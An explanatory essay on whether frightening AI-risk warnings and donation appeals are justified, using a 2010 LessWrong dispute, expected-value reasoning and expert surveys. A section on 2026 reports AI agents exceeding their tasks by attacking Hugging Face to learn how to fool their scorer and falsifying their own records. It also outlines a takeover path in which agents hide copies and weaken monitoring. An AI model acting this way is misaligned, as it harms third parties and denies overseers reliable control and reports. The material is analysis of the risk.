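# Whether public warnings about AI risk should be held back to avoid frightening people

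## The 2010 dispute over frightening claims and donations

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause very large harm, up to human extinction. The usual argument for taking it seriously starts from the premise that engineers may one day build a machine that outperforms people at most intellectual work, including designing better machines. The machine would pursue whatever goals its makers had managed to give it. If those goals differed from human ones in a way nobody had noticed, the machine could have both a reason to push people aside and the means to do it.

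People who believe AI is dangerous have to decide how to talk about it. Because the danger lies in the future, warnings rest largely on argument, and a warning of extinction can frighten those who accept it. Some critics hold that the evidence is too weak to justify frightening people or asking them for money. Others reply that nobody should suppress a thought or a warning because it distresses people. In August 2010, a man who was giving money to the cause gave an early, clear version of the critics' case on LessWrong, an internet forum.

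### The forum and the charity

LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and its errors. In 2010 its best-known writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who had spent two years writing a long series of linked essays that members call the Sequences. In 2000 he had started the Singularity Institute (SIAI), a charity for AI risk research now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its aim was "friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals its designers can show to be good for people. The institute was tiny, with a budget that one LessWrong member put at about half a million dollars a year. Its staff wrote in their introduction to the subject that they could not do all the necessary research and hoped to get others started.

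During the August exchange, Carl Shulman, a member who knew the institute's work closely, gave an explanation for why an organisation of this size supplied most of the public warnings. He said that science fiction and the early failures of AI research had left a stigma on the topic. Some AI researchers also feared that talk of long-term dangers would turn an ill-informed public against their field, as they thought had happened with genetically modified crops. Shulman's example was the philosopher David Chalmers, who put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at somewhat more than one half and took the possible disasters seriously, but had not spoken about any of this in public until the institute invited him to its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Academics at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also studied catastrophic risks, but one of the Singularity Institute's donors saw the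 Oxford group as a place for theory and did not expect it to act.

### XiXiDu's questions and Yudkowsky's replies

The critic wrote under the name XiXiDu and called his post "Should I believe what the SIAI claims?" He said that he had little formal education and that, although he could follow much of the reasoning on the site, he could not tell how far to believe it. The estimates seemed to him to depend on one another, with no independent support. No outsider had reviewed them, yet people were donating considerable sums. He also wondered why others who knew the ideas, including the novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, were not using all their influence to raise the alarm.

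In the comments, he asked more specifically for the data, formulas and variables, and for a worked example of how someone at the institute had gone from the arguments to a probability and then to a decision. Members told him to read the archives. He replied that he knew the arguments, and that academics he had tried to interest had skimmed the site and complained that its reasoning looked sound but lacked references. He wrote that what he had seen so far was "NOT sufficient to scare people up to the point of having nightmares" and to ask them for most of their money.

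Yudkowsky began with XiXiDu's example rather than the evidence about AI. XiXiDu had used a dispute in quantum mechanics to illustrate piling conclusions on an untested premise, and Yudkowsky asked whether he had read the essays on that subject. If he had and still could not see the answer, Yudkowsky suggested, the real question might be what someone not intelligent enough to follow the detailed arguments should believe about the institute. Yudkowsky wrote to another member that XiXiDu was one of the "noisemakers" who soak up attention and never start "pitching in".

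XiXiDu asked what counted as pitching in, since he donated to the institute and promoted it all over the web. Yudkowsky apologised, writing that he had completely misclassified XiXiDu and would take this as a concrete reason to doubt such quick judgements in future. He added that critics who are donors should say so, because the same words from a non-donor sound like an excuse for not helping. Another member pointed out that XiXiDu had said so in the post. The exchange dealt with XiXiDu's motives but not his request for data.

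Yudkowsky went through the list of claims only afterwards, and he hurried because the Summit was close. He told XiXiDu to weigh each cause by its expected value and give to the best one, and he left others to find the links.

Further down, one commenter restated the "castle in the air" objection in terms of probability. If a conclusion needs every step in a chain to hold, its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps, so ten independent steps at 90 per cent each leave only about 35 per cent. The commenter asked whether Yudkowsky was really so sure of every step. Yudkowsky replied that his argument involved hardly any chain. He called his main claims antipredictions, meaning claims that sound bold but only deny that one narrow possibility will come true. By this reasoning, one should expect machine minds not to run at human speed, because that is a single point in the vast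 range of speeds they could run at. Likewise, most possible minds do not share human values, so one should expect a mind to lack them unless someone has carefully designed it to share them.

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter and a sceptic about the institute, objected to this way of counting when another member used it. He argued that programmers do not pick minds at random but build particular programs, test them and sell them to customers who want something useful. The objection seems right but limited in scope. Counting possible minds gives a reason to think that good behaviour will not arise automatically, but it does not show how often careful builders will fail, which is a question about engineering.

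XiXiDu kept asking for more ordinary evidence. Yudkowsky said that the institute extrapolated in several steps from generalisations that evidence did support, and that nobody could expect experimental confirmation, since that would require a machine that had already destroyed the world. XiXiDu asked how such extrapolation differed from writing fiction. It would be absurd to demand that experiment, but anyone making the argument should still say how probable they think each step is, and why. A member called Gwern came nearest to satisfying XiXiDu by citing a chess program rated some 400 points above Garry Kasparov's best and a circuit, designed by an evolutionary algorithm, that worked for reasons its makers could not explain. XiXiDu said this was much closer to what he wanted, but he still could not judge whether it showed that a machine might become dangerous.

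Shulman also passed on estimates from the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky for years. Hanson gave about a 1 per cent chance that a small group's AI would quickly get ahead and take over the world, and somewhere between a 1 and 50 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route. In a survey at a Future of Humanity Institute conference on catastrophic risks, the median respondent gave 5 per cent for extinction through AI by 2100 and 19 per cent for extinction from all causes. Tyler remarked that people who travel to a conference on catastrophe are likely to have high estimates already. Shulman answered that most of them were experts on other dangers, such as asteroids and bioweapons. These estimates suggest that Yudkowsky was not the only person worried, but a range as wide as Hanson's 1 to 50 per cent gives little help to someone trying to work out how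 frightened to be.

On the lack of a short and complete statement of the case, Shulman simply agreed with XiXiDu.

In January 2011 XiXiDu added a note to the post. He felt that it was outdated and that he could do much better, but he was reluctant to delete it because it had more than 500 comments. He had improved the text slightly without changing its conclusions. The post is therefore best read as a set of questions from a worried donor.

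### Three questions in one complaint

XiXiDu's remark about nightmares and money combines three questions: whether the evidence warrants fear, whether it warrants a request for money, and whether distress is a reason for silence. Other cases from the same discussion suggest that one answer won't do for all three.

A member called multifoliaterose thought that a programme to prevent asteroid strikes, costing perhaps a few hundred million dollars, might be among the best ways to protect humanity. Tyler replied that the yearly probability of a strike is low and that most people are not too worried. Both could be right, since a danger may be worth spending money to prevent even if it is too unlikely to fear. A well-supported prediction can also frighten people without giving them any reason to donate. Astronomers expect the Sun to swell into a red giant billions of years from now and engulf the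 Earth. Nancy Lebovitz, another member, recalled that this had haunted her as a child, and that adults who told her how far off it was seemed to miss the point.

A request for money, unlike a warning, also has to be justified by a comparison with other dangers. In a follow-up post, multifoliaterose argued that even readers who accept that AI is dangerous must make this comparison before concluding that this charity is the best place to donate, and said that the institute had not published one. Two other objections in the same debate were that whoever asks for money carries the burden of proof and that incredible statements damage the cause. XiXiDu accepted AI as one serious risk among several and gave money, even though he guessed that the worst case would be about as bad as a local nuclear war.

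Shortly before the dispute, Yudkowsky had deleted a post by a member called Roko, whose speculation had led some readers to fear that a future AI would punish them. XiXiDu had heard that people, including some who worked for the institute, had suffered nightmares and worse, but he gave no names or numbers, so this is hearsay. Well into the thread, he admitted that the reaction to Roko's post had been his real subject. He had asked about the institute in general to avoid drawing attention back to the deleted post's contents, and he wanted to know whether the fear was justified before deciding whether to spread the material anyway.

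XiXiDu treated other people's distress as a reason to wait, but not as a reason to stay silent permanently. He complained of censorship because he doubted that its defenders could adequately justify it. That complaint was narrower than the principle that nobody should suppress a thought because it is disturbing, and the exchange was not a defence of that principle. The members who defended the institute against him argued that its reasoning was sound.

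### Alarm, distress and panic

Alarm here means fear or urgency that a message produces in its audience, whether or not the facts warrant it. Distress is suffering that a message or belief causes, such as anxiety, sleeplessness or despair. Panic is fear that leads people to act against their own or others' safety.

Tyler's most hostile comment shows why the difference between alarm, distress and panic matters. He compared the institute to a doomsday cult and wrote that the end of the world overstimulates human fear, so that caring people rush to warn their friends and spread "the panic". But rushing to warn a friend is alarm, and it may be sensible if the danger is real. Tyler also predicted that some of those who became convinced would neglect their plans for the future, or turn to violence and looting. That would be panic, but it was only a prediction. The nightmares that XiXiDu had heard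 about were distress, which people can feel without acting foolishly. Someone who wants to hold back a warning to prevent panic therefore needs evidence of how frightened people behave, which reports of nightmares do not provide.

### The forms restraint can take

Restraint means saying less, later or more mildly than one believes, in order not to alarm the audience. The plainest form is silence. The AI researchers in Shulman's account, who kept quiet about long-term dangers for fear of a public backlash, are an example. Their silence complicates one of XiXiDu's arguments, because he took the quiet of well-informed people as a sign that they might know of some reason not to worry. If some of them were quiet out of restraint, it was no such sign. (There are other motives too. One commenter suspected that members with doubts about the institute stayed silent because they feared ridicule, which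 is self-censorship of speech but has nothing to do with sparing anyone alarm.)

Delaying disclosure means planning to speak later, or at least leaving that decision open. XiXiDu did this when he withheld the content of Roko's post until he could find out whether the fear was justified.

A speaker can also choose milder wording without claiming more than anyone knows. Lebovitz had read that schoolteachers now routinely tell children who worry about the dying Sun that people will have found a solution by then. She thought this less than fully honest, though "not awful", and suggested saying instead that nobody knows whether there will still be people so far in the future, but if there are, they may well find a solution.

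Another option is to discuss a less frightening risk instead. For example, someone who privately fears extinction might give a talk about faulty software in cars. XiXiDu did something similar when he promoted the institute to strangers. He left out the dangers of AI, avoided the word "Singularity", and talked about research on ethical decision making. He did this because he expected people to dismiss the subject as nonsense, not because he wanted to avoid frightening them.

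Some people warn about AI without asking for donations. Vinge, for example, had written plainly that superhuman AI could lead to the physical extinction of the human race, and he did not follow this with an appeal for funds. Not asking counts as restraint only if the speaker believes money is needed and holds back to avoid adding to the alarm, and nothing in the thread suggests that this was true of Vinge.

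Finally, a person can decline to pursue a line of thought. A LessWrong member who heard that Roko's argument had given others nightmares, and so chose not to work out whether it was valid, would be censoring their own thinking, not just their speech. When Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post, he instead stopped another person's words from reaching readers.

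## When evidence is strong enough to justify a frightening warning

Someone who suspects a danger but keeps quiet because the evidence is thin needs a reason why thin evidence calls for silence. XiXiDu never set one out step by step, but his complaint about nightmares and donations suggests an argument of roughly this form:

1. A frightening claim needs evidence in proportion to the fear it causes.
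2. Arguments without observations are weak evidence.
3. The case for AI catastrophe rests mainly on such arguments.
4. So nobody should use it to frighten people yet.

The argument assumes there is a threshold of probability or quality of evidence above which a speaker may frighten people, but leaves open how high it is.

### Objections and replies

Few people would entirely reject the demand that more frightening warnings have stronger evidence, but it does not hold in every case. A doctor who tells a patient on a hunch that she has cancer does wrong even if the hunch turns out to be right. But someone who smells smoke at night is right to wake the whole house before looking for the fire, because a false alarm causes a few minutes of fright and a real fire could kill everybody. Here the severity of the harm makes the warning frightening and is also a reason to give it on less evidence. A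 defender of restraint can fairly reply that the family will know within minutes whether the house is on fire, whereas people who come to fear AI have no such check and may stay frightened for years. This means a false alarm about AI could do more harm, but it does not show that a more frightening warning always needs stronger evidence.

Another problem with the claim that arguments without observations are weak evidence is that observations are often missing only because nobody has looked. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) writes that at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, doctors searched the literature, found no study of whether the new virus passed between people, and told the public there was no evidence that it did, though they also had no evidence that it didn't. A commenter in the 2010 thread had similarly argued that the absence of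 dangerous machines so far doesn't count against the hypothesis that a future AI will be dangerous, because that hypothesis doesn't predict that anyone should have seen such a machine already.

The case for a warning therefore rests on arguments, and arguments about unprecedented events are easy to slant. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Alexander was answering, thinks they slant towards gloom, because it is much easier to describe how everything ends than how it keeps working. A Finnish member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to choose good causes by evidence, gives an example in *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a parable about alchemists who keep trying to turn lead into gold, although the king has threatened to execute those who fail, along with their villages. The critic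 took the gold to be godlike AI, an impossible goal, and the king's threat to be the bankruptcy awaiting the AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares had meant the gold to be the task of giving AI the right goals, and the king to be the AI that kills everyone. Because the parable fits two opposite conclusions so well, it is not evidence for either. An argument that takes a few steps from things people have measured still deserves some trust, though less than a measurement.

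The case for AI catastrophe no longer rests mainly on arguments, as it did in 2010, when Gwern's chess program and evolved circuit were about the best observations anyone offered.

Even if all the premises held, the word "yet" in the conclusion would be a problem, because it implies that better evidence will arrive in time to be useful. An earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of research by a large expert panel, called this an "evidence dilemma". Early government measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be useless, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* objects to phrases such as "impending risk" in a passage that admits how little evidence there is. The Finnish critic would rather have states prepare for crises in general, as Finland does by ensuring that vital services can continue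 through any emergency, and cover hypothetical AI threats that way. That seems sensible for power cuts and cyberattacks, but it would do little against the danger Yudkowsky has in mind, which would destroy any stockpiles too.

### A rule for when to warn

A short calculation gives the idea of a threshold a more exact form. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the good that a warning does if it is, and *C* the harm that the warning does if it is not. *C* covers the fear, the wasted effort and whatever trust the speaker loses over a false alarm. If silence counts as zero, the expected value of warning is

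*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

and this is greater than zero when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm (*C*) and a warning about a real danger does 99 units of good (*B*). The threshold is then 1/100, or 1 per cent. At a probability of 2 per cent, the expected value of warning is 0.02 × 99 − 0.98 × 1 = 1, so the speaker should warn. At 0.5 per cent, it is −0.5, so silence is better.

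The formula accounts for the smoke at night, and it shows that the demand for proportionate evidence is partly right and partly wrong. Fear adds to *C* and so raises the threshold, but the harm that a warning could prevent adds to *B* and lowers it. *B* also depends on whether anybody can act. If the audience can do almost nothing, *B* may be no larger than *C* however terrible the danger is, and the speaker should then keep quiet unless the danger is more likely than not. A speaker can also choose a course between full alarm and silence. Calmly reporting a small probability may achieve most of *B* with only a fraction of *C*.

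XiXiDu could have accepted all of this and still not known what to do, because he doubted *p*. Suppose a believer puts the danger at 10 per cent, and a critic thinks there is a one in ten chance that the believer's reasoning is sound. The critic puts the danger at one in ten thousand if the reasoning is unsound. The critic's own probability is then 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.01%, or just over 1 per cent, and with *B* at 99 the critic should warn. If the critic instead gives the reasoning a one in twenty chance of being sound, the result is about half a per cent, and the critic should stay silent. The formula does not help anyone decide how likely the reasoning is to be sound, which is what the two people disagree about.

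The critic also has a general reason to lower the believer's estimate. People who compare many possible catastrophes and pick the one with the most alarming estimate will tend to pick one that somebody has overestimated, an effect decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. This justifies lowering *p*, but the size of the reduction depends on how noisy the original estimates were, and nobody knows that for AI either.

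### The 1 per cent calculation

When XiXiDu asked for figures, one commenter in effect estimated the value of a warning. The commenter assumed a 1 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a hundred years, and that spending $10 million a year just to keep the danger in the public eye would cut this risk by a tenth, because people would take more care. Over a century, this would cost $1 billion. The commenter concluded that it would save an expected 1 million lives at $1,000 each, about as good as the most efficient conventional charities.

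The commenter understated the case. The world had about 6.8 billion people in 2010, so lowering the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would save an expected 6.8 million lives (6.8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1), at a cost of about $147 each. This is an average over very different outcomes, because the spending has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

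The cost per life saved is the total spending divided by the product of the number of people alive, the risk, and the share of the risk that the spending removes. The table shows how this cost changes when one or two of the assumptions change.

| Change to the assumptions | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 million | $147 |
| Risk of 10% | 68 million | $15 |
| Risk of 0.1% | 680,000 | $1,471 |
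| Spending removes a hundredth of the risk | 680,000 | $1,471 |
| Spending removes a hundred-thousandth of the risk | 680 | $1.47 million |
| The same cut costs $100 million a year | 6.8 million | $1,471 |
| Risk of 0.1%, and spending removes a hundredth of it | 68,000 | $14,706 |
| 8.3 billion people, about today's number | 8.3 million | $120 |

A tenfold error in any of the numbers changes the result tenfold, and errors in the same direction multiply. The share of the risk removed is a much larger source of uncertainty than the population, and it has the least support of any of the figures. If the spending removed only 1.5 per cent of the risk instead of 10 per cent, the cost would be back at about $1,000 a life, and the commenter gave no reason to prefer one figure to the other. Publicity could even increase the risk, for instance by making more people want to build the machine.

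XiXiDu objected to an earlier number in the chain, the 1 per cent, because he could not see where it came from. He also disliked any reasoning that began with "let's assume". The commenter answered that treating the danger as zero is an assumption too. Another member explained why a better estimate wasn't possible for AI. Asteroids move in predictable orbits and the Moon's craters record past impacts, so astronomers can calculate the risk. With engineered germs, researchers can generalise from existing diseases, but there are many more gaps. There is no precedent for a machine as intelligent as its makers and able to rewrite itself. This is a good explanation of why the estimate is poor, but it doesn't improve the estimate, and the precise-looking $147 deserves no more confidence than the 1 per cent and the tenth that went into it.

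Another reply in the thread was that the calculation leaves out the generations who will never be born if humanity dies out. Counting ten future people for each person alive would lower the cost to about $15. Counting a million would lower it to a small fraction of a cent, and almost any risk, however doubtful, would then seem worth the money.

### Jonas's rule and the problem of terrible stories

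The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas accepted something close to that result. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), he argued that when a technology might destroy humanity, the bad prognosis takes priority over the good one. He reasoned that people can set off effects they cannot foresee. Evolution proceeds by small steps and can survive its mistakes, but modern technology takes large steps that nobody may be able to reverse. He held that people may gamble with their own lives, but that no gain could entitle anyone to gamble with the existence of humanity.

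Jonas also thought fear was useful, because people find out what they value by imagining its loss. He concluded that they have a duty to imagine distant harm and let themselves be moved by it. For him, a frightening forecast is part of how people learn what is at stake, which is almost the opposite of XiXiDu's view.

In terms of the formula, Jonas lets *B* grow without limit, so the threshold *C*/(*B* + *C*) shrinks towards zero and any probability above zero is enough. The obvious objection is that this would justify a warning about any story that is terrible enough. XiXiDu raised a version of this objection when he asked how the case for AI risk differed from the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the world. He thought someone clever could write a thousand posts about that as well. A member replied that natural particles collide at far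 higher energies than the machine can reach and the world is still here, while nobody has ever observed a human-level intelligence with access to its own source code. The reply is sound, but it relies on a reason to think one of the stories very improbable. So people still have to judge probabilities to use Jonas's rule, although the rule seemed to make that unnecessary.

Predictions of catastrophe can also conflict. Suppose that only advanced AI could stop some future plague from killing everyone. Jonas's rule would then give priority to both the bad prognosis about building AI and the bad prognosis about not building it, so we could not use it to choose between them. The rule is more useful for putting the burden of proof on a company that wants to take the gamble of building advanced AI. It is much less help to someone deciding whether to frighten a neighbour who has no say in the matter.

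### Uncertainty is not safety

Alexander argues that Cowen makes the opposite mistake. Cowen wrote that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and that nobody can foresee what AI will bring, but that people should go ahead with it. In his view, extinction is a distant possibility, but so is every other future anyone might describe. Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the inference that things will be fine because nobody knows what will happen.

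Alexander tries three ways to repair the argument, using the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. The first is to start from how rarely anything wipes out humanity, but nobody knows which record to use. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, but in perhaps a dozen cases a more intelligent human species arose from an earlier one, and by Alexander's count the newcomers replaced their predecessors every time. The second is to list a hundred things the aliens might want and give "kill everyone" a one in a hundred chance, which assumes they are all equally likely. The third is to assign zero probability to anything unproven, which was the doctors' error about the virus.

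These points count against Cowen's conclusion, but Alexander goes further and says that under total uncertainty one should assign a probability of 50 per cent. This is the same reasoning as in the list of a hundred alien motives, with only two items on the list. Ignorance gives no more support to 50 per cent than to 1 per cent. Alexander says his own estimate of 33 per cent for extinction comes from having thought about the question a lot, but readers need to see that thinking before they can rely on the estimate. It remains true, and important for the question of restraint, that a critic who says nobody knows has not yet given a reason to put *p* below the threshold.

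### What AI agents did in 2026

The greatest change in the evidence since 2010 is that researchers have now seen AI systems do harmful things nobody asked them to do. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) through hacking exercises, some of which were unintentionally impossible. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

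The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer of their exercises worked, so that they could fool it. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the records they evaluated.

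The investigation had limits. The records were so long that the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and a small fraction of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could remove confidential material, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The agents were also doing hacking exercises at the time, so the incident reveals less about how they would behave on ordinary tasks, such as booking a flight. But the incident was not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 incidents in which agents built by the large AI companies went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results.

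### What experts estimate

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent. Both men know the technology well, but we cannot infer what the whole field thinks from two people who felt strongly enough to speak out.

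Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field. The 2023 round included a question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. In the next round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026, the median rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article.

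The rise is notable, but the figure is uncertain. AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 researchers, and only about one in ten replied. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them take the point of view of people who already believe in an existential threat. If others refused for the same reason, the results are too high. On the other hand, the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. Wording also affects the answers. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they put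 the 50 per cent point at 2098. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much selection matters too. The audience for a talk on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on an adapted version of the extinction question before the talk began.

In May and June 2026, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel it runs more precise questions about the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two cases. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the chance is 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, the chance is 1 per cent by 2030 and 10 per cent by 2100. Under the 1 per cent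 threshold from the earlier example, this expert should stay silent about the next few years if progress is slow, hesitate if it is fast, and warn about the century in either case. A warning therefore needs to give a date as well as a probability.

The median expert also gave a 62 per cent chance that, by the end of 2050, an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The case for warning about harms of that size does not depend on a disputed threshold. Such warnings may also be closer to what many specialists worry about. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that concerned them most up to 2030. The category of weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 per cent chose it, and the concentration of power and disinformation followed close behind.

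The attack has not produced agreement either. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the survey, says 30.4 per cent answered "very plausible", 33.3 per cent "somewhat plausible" and 7.8 per cent "not at all". The sample is small, and respondents could have taken "plausible" to mean one chance in two or one in fifty.

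In 2010, XiXiDu's academic acquaintances complained that the reasoning on LessWrong lacked references. That complaint is out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, among many other sources, a RAND Corporation study of extinction risk from AI and a paper arguing that AI could disempower humanity in the near term. This literature shows that scholars take the question seriously, which partly answers the charge of fantasy, but it does not show what they will conclude. The report came out in February, so it does not cover the events of July.

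### Which steps the evidence supports

The argument for catastrophe is that AI systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend, hide this and resist correction, become far more capable than people, and gain enough power to kill or permanently subdue everyone.

The incidents of 2026 are good evidence for the claim about unintended aims. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company, and hundreds of them did. In 2010 Yudkowsky had only an argument that a machine would have the wrong goals unless someone designed it with great care. Tyler's objection that programmers test their products and sell what customers want is now harder to rely on, because the agents attacked while their makers were testing them. The evidence that agents hide what they do is weaker. Some falsified records, but they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and nobody has yet seen a large group of agents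 try to deceive the people in charge of them over a long period.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident feels to her more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover. In the path she has in mind, agents would set up a hidden group of copies inside an AI company, draw newer and more capable models into it, and weaken the systems that watch for such things. As the company handed over more of its work, the group would come to control how the next models were built. If governments and armies depended on those models by then, the group could seize real power. She thinks agents will probably be able to take the first step within about six months.

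Each of these later steps is still untested. The attack wound down within days, as many of the agents' runs ended, and the agents were not trying hard to stay hidden. Cotra's "halfway" also describes progress through a process that nobody has seen completed, and the second half may be much harder than the first. A commenter on her post offers a milder reading, in which the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, and sent messages or hid information because it helped. That would make the incident less sinister but not much more comforting, because the classic argument for AI risk doesn't require malice, only a system that pursues its task by means its owners would forbid.

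### Sceptics who still call the case non-evidential

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* predates the attack, but raises an objection that applies directly to it. The Finnish critic complains of "evidence mismatch", or taking evidence for one thing as evidence for another. The critic's example is METR's earlier finding that AI systems can complete longer and longer programming tasks, which others cite to predict progress in every kind of work. Someone who cites cheating in a hacking test to show that AI will take over the world would make the same mistake. The critic also rejects forecasting models built on guesses, citing a local saying that a skilled Excel user can justify any decision. Extinction through AI, the critic argues, is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

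One commenter asked what counted as "evidence-based". The critic wanted high-quality studies that other researchers had confirmed. The commenter objected that this standard excluded weak evidence, which should still count for a little, and that leaving things as they are is also a decision made on the same poor information. The critic answered that the real alternative to spending on AI risk is spending on causes with proven benefits. That is a strong argument about spending but a weaker one against warnings, because a researcher who describes what the agents did to Hugging Face takes no money away from those causes.

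The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He focuses on the step in which machines improve themselves until they far exceed people. He grants that some systems already rewrite parts of their own software and find better training algorithms. But nobody has shown that such improvements can keep one another going without human direction. He compares this with attempts to make life in the laboratory. After seventy years, chemists can produce many of a cell's components but cannot get them to work together as a living thing.

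Klainerman's comparison is a useful reminder that having the parts of a process is not the same as having the process. It would be more persuasive if the two fields had progressed at a similar pace, but by his own account AI has made very rapid advances in mathematics while the synthesis of life seems further off than ever. Cotra's path also depends less than Klainerman supposes on machines inventing new sciences. It requires models to keep improving, which their makers are working hard to achieve, and people to keep giving them work. He objects most to "sweeping predictions presented with unwarranted certainty", and a prediction of 10 per cent is not one of those. A reader could share all his doubts about self-improvement and still put the danger at 1 per cent. If *B* is ninety-nine times *C*, the cases for warning and for silence are equally strong at that probability.

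## Asking for money on the strength of a frightening claim

Someone may have good grounds for a frightening warning but not for asking the audience for money. People who live on donations gain when their listeners are afraid, and honest people judge less well when they stand to gain, even if only a little. In a 2011 interview, the Singularity Institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year and another senior researcher $36,000. Nobody there was getting rich from alarm, but people also want their project to survive, and a charity whose donors are frightened has little reason to look for facts that would calm them. Donors also face a selection effect, because even if every charity is sincere, the ones with the most frightening beliefs may raise the most money and so reach the most people.

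Donors also cannot check what they are paying for. If a clinic treats a group of patients who each have a 10 per cent chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, and only 5 per cent of them have one, the treatment probably works. But a charity might say it has cut the chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe would be 99.2 per cent likely if that were true and 99 per cent likely if the charity had done nothing, so donors would learn almost nothing from it. Even well-informed donors have this problem. In a conversation between Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave to the institute, said he would like to see "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. He admitted that it was hard to say what such tools were worth, because nobody knew how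 soon they would be needed, and Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue.

Money donated to one charity could have gone to another, as multifoliaterose pointed out in 2010. A warning without a request for money takes up only some attention.

In one respect, though, a request for money is easier to justify than a warning, because people can turn down the request but can't undo having heard the warning. Anyone who sincerely thinks that money would help prevent a catastrophe also has a good reason to ask for it, and it would be odd if they never did.

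### What a donor has to believe

Before giving, a donor has to accept that the risk is real, that this organisation reduces it, and that more money would help. Suppose a man is collecting money for a wall to protect a town from a river that is likely to flood. He may be right about the river but be building the wall in the wrong place, or he may be building it in the right place but already have all the bricks he can lay.

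Karnofsky's view of the Singularity Institute was close to this. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but that he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In the 2011 interview he told the staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that a badly designed AI could end humanity, but he doubted the team. It had few achievements he would call impressive, such as patents, commercial products or publications outside philosophy, and people he expected to be better judges than he was mostly ignored its arguments. The staff named Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel as supporters. They said they were reluctant to publish or sell anything that could help people build AI, because it might bring the danger closer. Karnofsky suggested that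 they prove themselves with something harmless, such as software for translation or speech recognition.

His test is rough, because a good translation program would show that the staff were capable but not that their theory of safe AI was sound. Still, it is hard to think of a better test for an outsider. The staff may have had a good reason for having little to show, but no donor could verify it.

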